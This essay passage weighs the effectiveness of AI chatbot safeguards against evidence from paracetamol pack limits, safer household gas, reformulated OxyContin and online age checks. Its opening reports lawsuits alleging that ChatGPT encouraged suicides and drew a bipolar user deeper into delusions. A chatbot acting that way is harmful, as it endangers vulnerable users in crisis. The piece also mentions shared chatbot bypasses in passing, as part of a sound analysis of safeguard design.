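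Later lawsuits make similar allegations. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

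In another case, a man with bipolar disorder says he told ChatGPT about his intense delusions. He alleges that, because it lacked safeguards, the chatbot drew him further into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Refusals protect poorly against this kind of harm because someone describing a delusion may never ask for anything forbidden, and each reply might seem friendly when read alone. The model, or another system monitoring it, would have to detect changes in the person's state over the whole conversation.

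Lawsuits are also a skewed sample, because they come from cases that ended terribly and from families who found the conversations afterwards. They leave out people who followed a chatbot's advice to call a crisis line, since those people have no reason to sue.

### How often these conversations happen

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

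These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people who are already suicidal may turn to it for help. Even a 1% failure rate in the safeguards would affect 12,000 of those 1.2 million people in a week.

A system that recognised every one of these users but also wrongly flagged 1% of everybody else would flag about 8 million people by mistake each week, and roughly seven out of eight flags would be wrong. A company could reasonably respond to a flag by showing a crisis line number, which would do little harm to a wrongly flagged user. Calling the police or a relative on the same evidence would do much more harm.

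### What the companies changed

In the months after the Raines sued, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering, even if the user had chosen a different model. It also made crisis lines easier to reach. About three weeks before the lawsuit, it had introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In August 2025 it had said it was considering letting users name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could help them reach.

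Parental controls followed in September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off some features. If the system detects possible signs of acute distress, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent. Human review should remove many false alarms before they reach families, who might otherwise learn to ignore the alerts.

The controls protect only teenagers whose parents set them up. The teenager has to agree to the link and can later remove it, although the parent is then told. A teenager can also avoid the controls by opening another account, which takes hardly any skill. The controls therefore probably work best in families where parents and children already talk about such things.

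Age prediction doesn't depend on parents. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used signals such as an account's age and the times of day it is used to estimate whether its user is under 18. If the system classifies the user as a minor, it applies stricter protections by default, and misclassified adults can prove their age. This puts some of the burden on adults, but it also covers teenagers who would never have asked for protection. A teenager could try to seem older, though it isn't obvious how, and many won't know that the system estimates their age.

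Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, made a more drastic change in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A complete block doesn't weaken as a conversation goes on, but it takes the product away from every teenager who used it harmlessly, and some of them may have moved to a less careful competitor.

### Evidence that the changes helped

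Most of the published evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests. In October 2025, the company reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version, which cut failures by about three fifths. OpenAI also said the new model remained over 95% reliable in long conversations, which would be a large improvement on the weakness it had admitted in August.

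These percentages are hard to apply to real users. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult test conversations, so the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to all 1.2 million people. The company also set the standard for a good answer, and the clinicians it asked to judge the model's answers in mental health conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

More importantly, the tests measured what the model wrote, not what happened to users afterwards. A model that refused every time might still leave people worse off if they felt rejected and stopped talking to anyone. A mediocre answer might help by keeping someone occupied until the worst had passed. To find out, OpenAI could introduce a change to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and compare how many in each group contact a crisis line. Comparing deaths would be much harder, because they are rare and the company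 seldom learns of them.

The effect of refusing a person in crisis also depends on how easily they would find another source and whether they would still want to. A determined criminal can come back the next day with a better plan, but a suicidal crisis may be over by then. That is one reason restricting access to dangerous means has saved lives in other settings.

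## Population data on restricted medicines, drugs and age checks

Governments have restricted medicines, drugs and websites with barriers that many people can get round, and official statistics record what happened afterwards across whole populations. Studies of AI safeguards seldom measure population-wide outcomes, and they usually don't track people who switch to another source. A national death rate includes those people, so it reflects the effects of switching without researchers having to follow individuals. But a new barrier usually applies to everyone in a country at once, which leaves no control group, so researchers have to separate its effect from those of other changes at the time.

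### Smaller packs of painkillers

In September 1998, the UK limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller that can cause fatal liver damage in overdose, to 16 tablets in ordinary shops and 32 in pharmacies. Retailers also agreed to sell no more than 32 tablets at a time. This is a weak barrier, since customers can go to another shop. The law also restricted aspirin so that people wouldn't switch to it, according to Morgan and colleagues' *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (2007).

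Deaths from paracetamol poisoning in England and Wales fell by 27%, from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the law restricting pack sizes to 154 a year in the six years after it. But Morgan and colleagues found little evidence that the law caused the fall. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) accepted that readers might find this puzzling in their commentary on the study, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* Morgan and colleagues reached their conclusion because they also looked at wider trends in fatal poisoning. If deaths from other drugs fall at the same time, better treatment or a general decline in suicide could account for both falls.

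*Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* reports more favourable results for England and Wales: smaller overdoses, fewer deaths and fewer liver transplants, though these effects didn't appear in Scotland, which had the same law. Ireland introduced lower limits in 2001, of 12 tablets in shops and 24 in pharmacies, and allowed only one pack per purchase. Calls to its poisons centre suggest that overdoses became smaller over the next two years.

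Scottish hospitals still admit about 5,800 people a year with paracetamol poisoning, according to *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*. If the limits work, they may do so mainly by reducing how much people have at home to take in a crisis. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, supports smaller packs for this reason. Smaller packs are unlikely to stop people from overdosing again, according to the study, which recommends better care after the first overdose.

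### Poisonous gas in British homes

The evidence is stronger for a barrier that nobody could bypass. Until the 1960s, the gas piped into British homes could produce lethal amounts of carbon monoxide, and many people used it to kill themselves. Suppliers then gradually replaced it with non-poisonous gas.

*Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, reports that gas suicides in England and Wales fell by about 85% between 1962–63 and 1970–71, and suicides overall fell by 33%. Based on the review's figures, the increase in suicides by other methods offset only about 8% of the fall in gas suicides.

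The results in Scotland were much worse. Gas suicides there fell by 95% between 1962 and 1975, but suicides overall fell by only 10%, because an increase in other methods offset about three quarters of the fall in gas suicides. Some of that increase might have happened even without the change in the gas supply. In Northern Ireland, gas suicides disappeared, but by 1988 the overall suicide rate was far higher than in 1964. The violent conflict there makes it hard to tell what effect the change in gas had.

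The English result also depends on the method of analysis. By another estimate in the review, suicides by other methods were 28% higher after the change, which would offset about two fifths of the fall. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* therefore goes too far in saying that the British decline had no compensating increase. Across 13 countries that made their domestic gas safer, suicides by other methods rose in eight, fell in two and didn't change in three, according to *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of earlier reviews.

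Researchers can also test the idea in reverse by studying periods when a dangerous method became more available. *Suicide epidemics* examined men and women in three periods when gas poisoning was spreading, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Overall suicide rates rose in five of the six groups. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, gas suicides rose by 7.4 per 100,000 and other suicides fell by only 0.9, so most of the men who died by gas would apparently not have killed themselves in another way.

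### Why obstacles can save lives

The usual explanation is that many suicidal crises are short. Gas was in the kitchen and needed no preparation. Once it was gone, a person had to think of and arrange another method, and by then the impulse might have passed. A delay of a few hours could therefore save even someone who knew of other methods.

An obstacle can also save lives by leading people to a less deadly alternative. In Samoa, suicides rose after a highly poisonous weedkiller arrived and fell after the government banned it. Attempts didn't follow the same pattern, so people evidently went on attempting suicide but more of them survived. Sri Lanka's suicide rate halved after a series of bans on the most toxic pesticides, and suicides by other methods didn't rise to compensate, according to *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides*.

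If restrictions work because crises are short, a chatbot's refusal has to delay the person until the crisis passes. If they work because the alternatives are less deadly, a refusal can help even someone who immediately looks elsewhere, as long as what they find is less dangerous.

Child-resistant caps on medicine bottles work by requiring skill rather than by adding delay. Most adults can open one in seconds, but the toddlers it is meant to protect can't. It would be odd to criticise the cap for stopping only unskilled people, since they are the ones in danger. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards that protect confused or inexperienced users from themselves, but not to safeguards against crime.

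### OxyContin and heroin

A delay does much less to stop people who are dependent on a drug, because they will still want it tomorrow. OxyContin is a prescription opioid painkiller that was widely misused in the US. In August 2010, its manufacturer replaced it with a version that was harder to abuse.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that opioid consumption stopped rising in the month the pill was reformulated. Heroin deaths began to climb a month later, and rose faster where heroin and opioids had been easier to get. The researchers estimate that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented, so data on OxyContin alone would have made the change look like a success.

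*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reached a similar conclusion by comparing states. Heroin deaths rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most before the change. A nationwide rise in heroin use wouldn't by itself explain that difference. Alpert and colleagues found less evidence that total opioid deaths fell more in those states, possibly because people also moved to fentanyl and other synthetic opioids, which can be more dangerous than the original pills.

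Drug policy experts call this the balloon effect, because a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another. But the early death figures may miss a later benefit. Alpert told the American Economic Association that the new pill might reduce the number of people who start misusing opioids, even if it drove existing users to heroin. AI safeguards could similarly reduce the number of people who start using chatbots for crime.

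### Making risky behaviour safer

Harm reduction accepts that some people will do something dangerous and tries to make it less dangerous. Needle exchanges, for instance, give clean equipment to people who inject drugs so they don't catch HIV or hepatitis from sharing needles. The World Health Organization recommends them. Critics object that exchanges encourage drug use by making it safer and making it seem more acceptable. Most research has not found that exchanges lead more people to use drugs, but the objection is reasonable in principle, because a large enough increase in use could outweigh the lower risk to each user.

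Telling someone which drugs are dangerous to combine is a form of harm reduction. If a chatbot refuses, that person has the same drugs and less information, unless the refusal persuades them not to take any. This argument doesn't apply to fraud or weapons, because making those activities safer for the user doesn't protect the victim.

### Age checks in Britain and the United States

Websites that check visitors' ages offer a closer comparison with AI, because users can switch to another site in seconds or hide their location with software. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required effective age checks on sites that allow pornography. A sample of 32 services carried out more than 69 million checks in the second half of that year, according to the communications regulator Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography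 sites had checks and another ten blocked British visitors.

Estimated daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. Some of that fall may not be real, because the data miss people who had already switched on a VPN, a service that can make a user appear to be in another country. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million. Traffic also grew at 10 of 17 sites without age checks, and at one it more than doubled. The figures combine adults and children, so they don't measure how far the checks achieved their purpose.

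American data separate these responses more clearly. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed individuals' browsing as states introduced age checks. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top adult sites, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites without checks, and 10 stopped. The checks therefore stopped about 10% of viewing overall, or about a fifth of the viewing they affected. *Age verification and public adaptation* similarly found that searches for a large site without checks rose by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%.

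### Which children get past the checks

Ofcom recorded the browsing of 701 British children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026 (*Children’s Passive Online Measurement Pornography services*, 2026). In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and nearly two thirds of all visits lasted under ten seconds, which suggests that many children left when they met a check.

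The remaining activity was very uneven. Boys made 93% of the visits, and 13- and 14-year-olds were more than twice as likely as 8- and 9-year-olds to visit a site. One child spent almost 16 hours on pornography sites in the month, more than all the others combined, so Ofcom analysed that child's data separately. Among the other visitors, a tenth accounted for 78% of the time. A barrier can look effective on average even if it hardly affects a few persistent users.

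Ofcom changed its methods after an earlier round of the study, so it can't say whether fewer children visited these sites than before. Five children who visited them in both rounds provide a hint. Their combined visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8 after it introduced checks, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy went from using a single site for 26 minutes to trying 25 sites over an hour, and he spent nearly half of that time on one without a check.

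Few children say they get round the checks deliberately. In Ofcom's surveys, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how, but only 5% said they had done so in the past year, though some may not have admitted it. A quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months (16% of those aged 11 or 12 and 31% of those aged 16 or 17), but only 5% of children had used one to reach things meant for older people. People who know how to bypass a barrier may still not do it, like the advanced computer users who usually heeded browser warnings.

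On social media, the rules seem to have changed little. Before the duties took effect, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds remembered seeing harmful content in the past four weeks, compared with 73% a few months afterwards. Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) also found no significant change over the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Some large platforms guess users' ages from their behaviour, and Ofcom doubts this works. Age checks also can't protect children from harmful posts that a platform fails to recognise.

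### Australia's ban for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the ban and again about three months after it began. The share with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). But the share who had used at least one restricted platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because children can watch some platforms without logging in or use someone else's account.

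Most children who kept their accounts needed little skill to do so. Half said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% said their account listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said the platform had guessed their age wrongly. VPNs and help from parents were less common. These results are better evidence that platforms hadn't put up a barrier than that children could get past one.

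Some children seem to have switched to other services. Children used messaging apps and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest, which eSafety doesn't count among the restricted platforms, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reported that use of AI chatbots didn't change significantly. Boys used social media less often than before, while girls used it as often as before and messaged more often.

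After the ban, the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The increase was limited to parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some parents may have wrongly assumed that the ban was keeping their children off social media, or children may have become more secretive.

This is a reason for caution about the more impressive result in The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026), where account ownership fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. The figures apparently come from a survey of parents about six weeks after the ban, described in eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions*, and parents can't report accounts they don't know about. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16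 social media age ban*, but a child can have several accounts and open new ones.

The ban could still become more effective as habits change. The share of children who said most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. If children joined mainly because their friends had, the ban could eventually reduce use even among those who could easily bypass it.

### What separates success from failure

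For each barrier, the table gives the estimated share of blocked behaviour that returned because people got round the barrier or switched to something else. The first two figures come from the review of gas suicides and include any rise in suicides by other methods as substitution.

| Barrier | What it blocked | Share that came back |
|---|---|---|
| Safer gas, England and Wales | Gas suicides | About 8%, or 40% on the other estimate |
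| Safer gas, Scotland | Gas suicides | About 76% |
| Reformulated OxyContin, US | Opioid deaths | About 100% |
| Age checks, US | Hours on sites that added checks | About 80% |

When people only switch and don't bypass, this share equals 1/u in the formula for the harm a safeguard prevents. Based on the earlier uplift estimates, it would be about 70% for novices in the laboratory and 22% to 50% for hackers who have to use an older model. Refusing hacking requests might therefore work better than the American age checks, but only while attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere.

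Impulsiveness helps explain why safer gas saved lives and the new OxyContin apparently didn't. Among the people AI safeguards are meant to stop, users in crisis are the clearest example of people acting on impulse. Some teenagers who make a fake sexual image of a classmate may also be acting on a whim and lose interest after a refusal. Professional criminals are more persistent. The ransomware seller whom Anthropic banned had been in business for months, and the Binance thieves spent about five months preparing, so a delay would have to outlast a passing impulse by a long way to stop people like them.

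Most AI safeguards are less effective because close substitutes are available. The gas supply changed for every home, and no rival company offered the poisonous kind. But a person whom ChatGPT refuses can open another chatbot in seconds, much like someone who finds an adult site without an age check. In the American study, half of the viewing hours were on sites that had never restricted access, so stricter checks on other sites couldn't have affected them. One company's refusals are similarly limited while competitors' models and open-weight models still answer.

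Barriers also fail faster when people can easily share a way round them. Someone who gets round a limit on pack sizes has to make an extra trip each time, and can't make it for a stranger. A VPN works on many sites once installed, and thousands of people can use a published chatbot bypass until the developer blocks it. Sharing a workaround is less effective against safeguards that users face each time, such as a delay and a second person's approval for a large payment. Age and identity checks fall in between, since they can be hard to fake but easy to pass with a willing adult's help.
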